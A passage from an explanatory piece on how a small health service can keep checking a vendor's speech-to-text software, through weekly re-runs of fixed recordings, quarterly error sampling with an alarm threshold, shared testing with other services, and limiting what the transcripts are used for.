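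The vendor may update the software without telling her. Her contract should require notice, as the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest, but a small service may not be able to insist on it. She can also run the same fifty recordings through the software every week. If the software normally gives identical transcripts for identical recordings, any difference shows that something has changed.

The quarterly sample catches changes that nobody noticed, such as a new phone network or a rise in the number of people calling from the street. Suppose she checks 150 calls and investigates if 21 or more have an uncaught error. If the true rate is still 8.9 percent, she gets a false alarm in about 3 percent of quarters. If the rate has risen to 15 percent, she has about a two in three chance of noticing it in the first quarter.

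A small service may lack the resources for any of this. It can join with others that use the same product, so that each tests the software on its own nurses and they share the results on accents. Or it can limit what the software does. If nurses themselves write down every dose and address, and use the transcript only to fill in the rest of the record, a transcription error can do much less harm, and testing on fifty calls may be enough.
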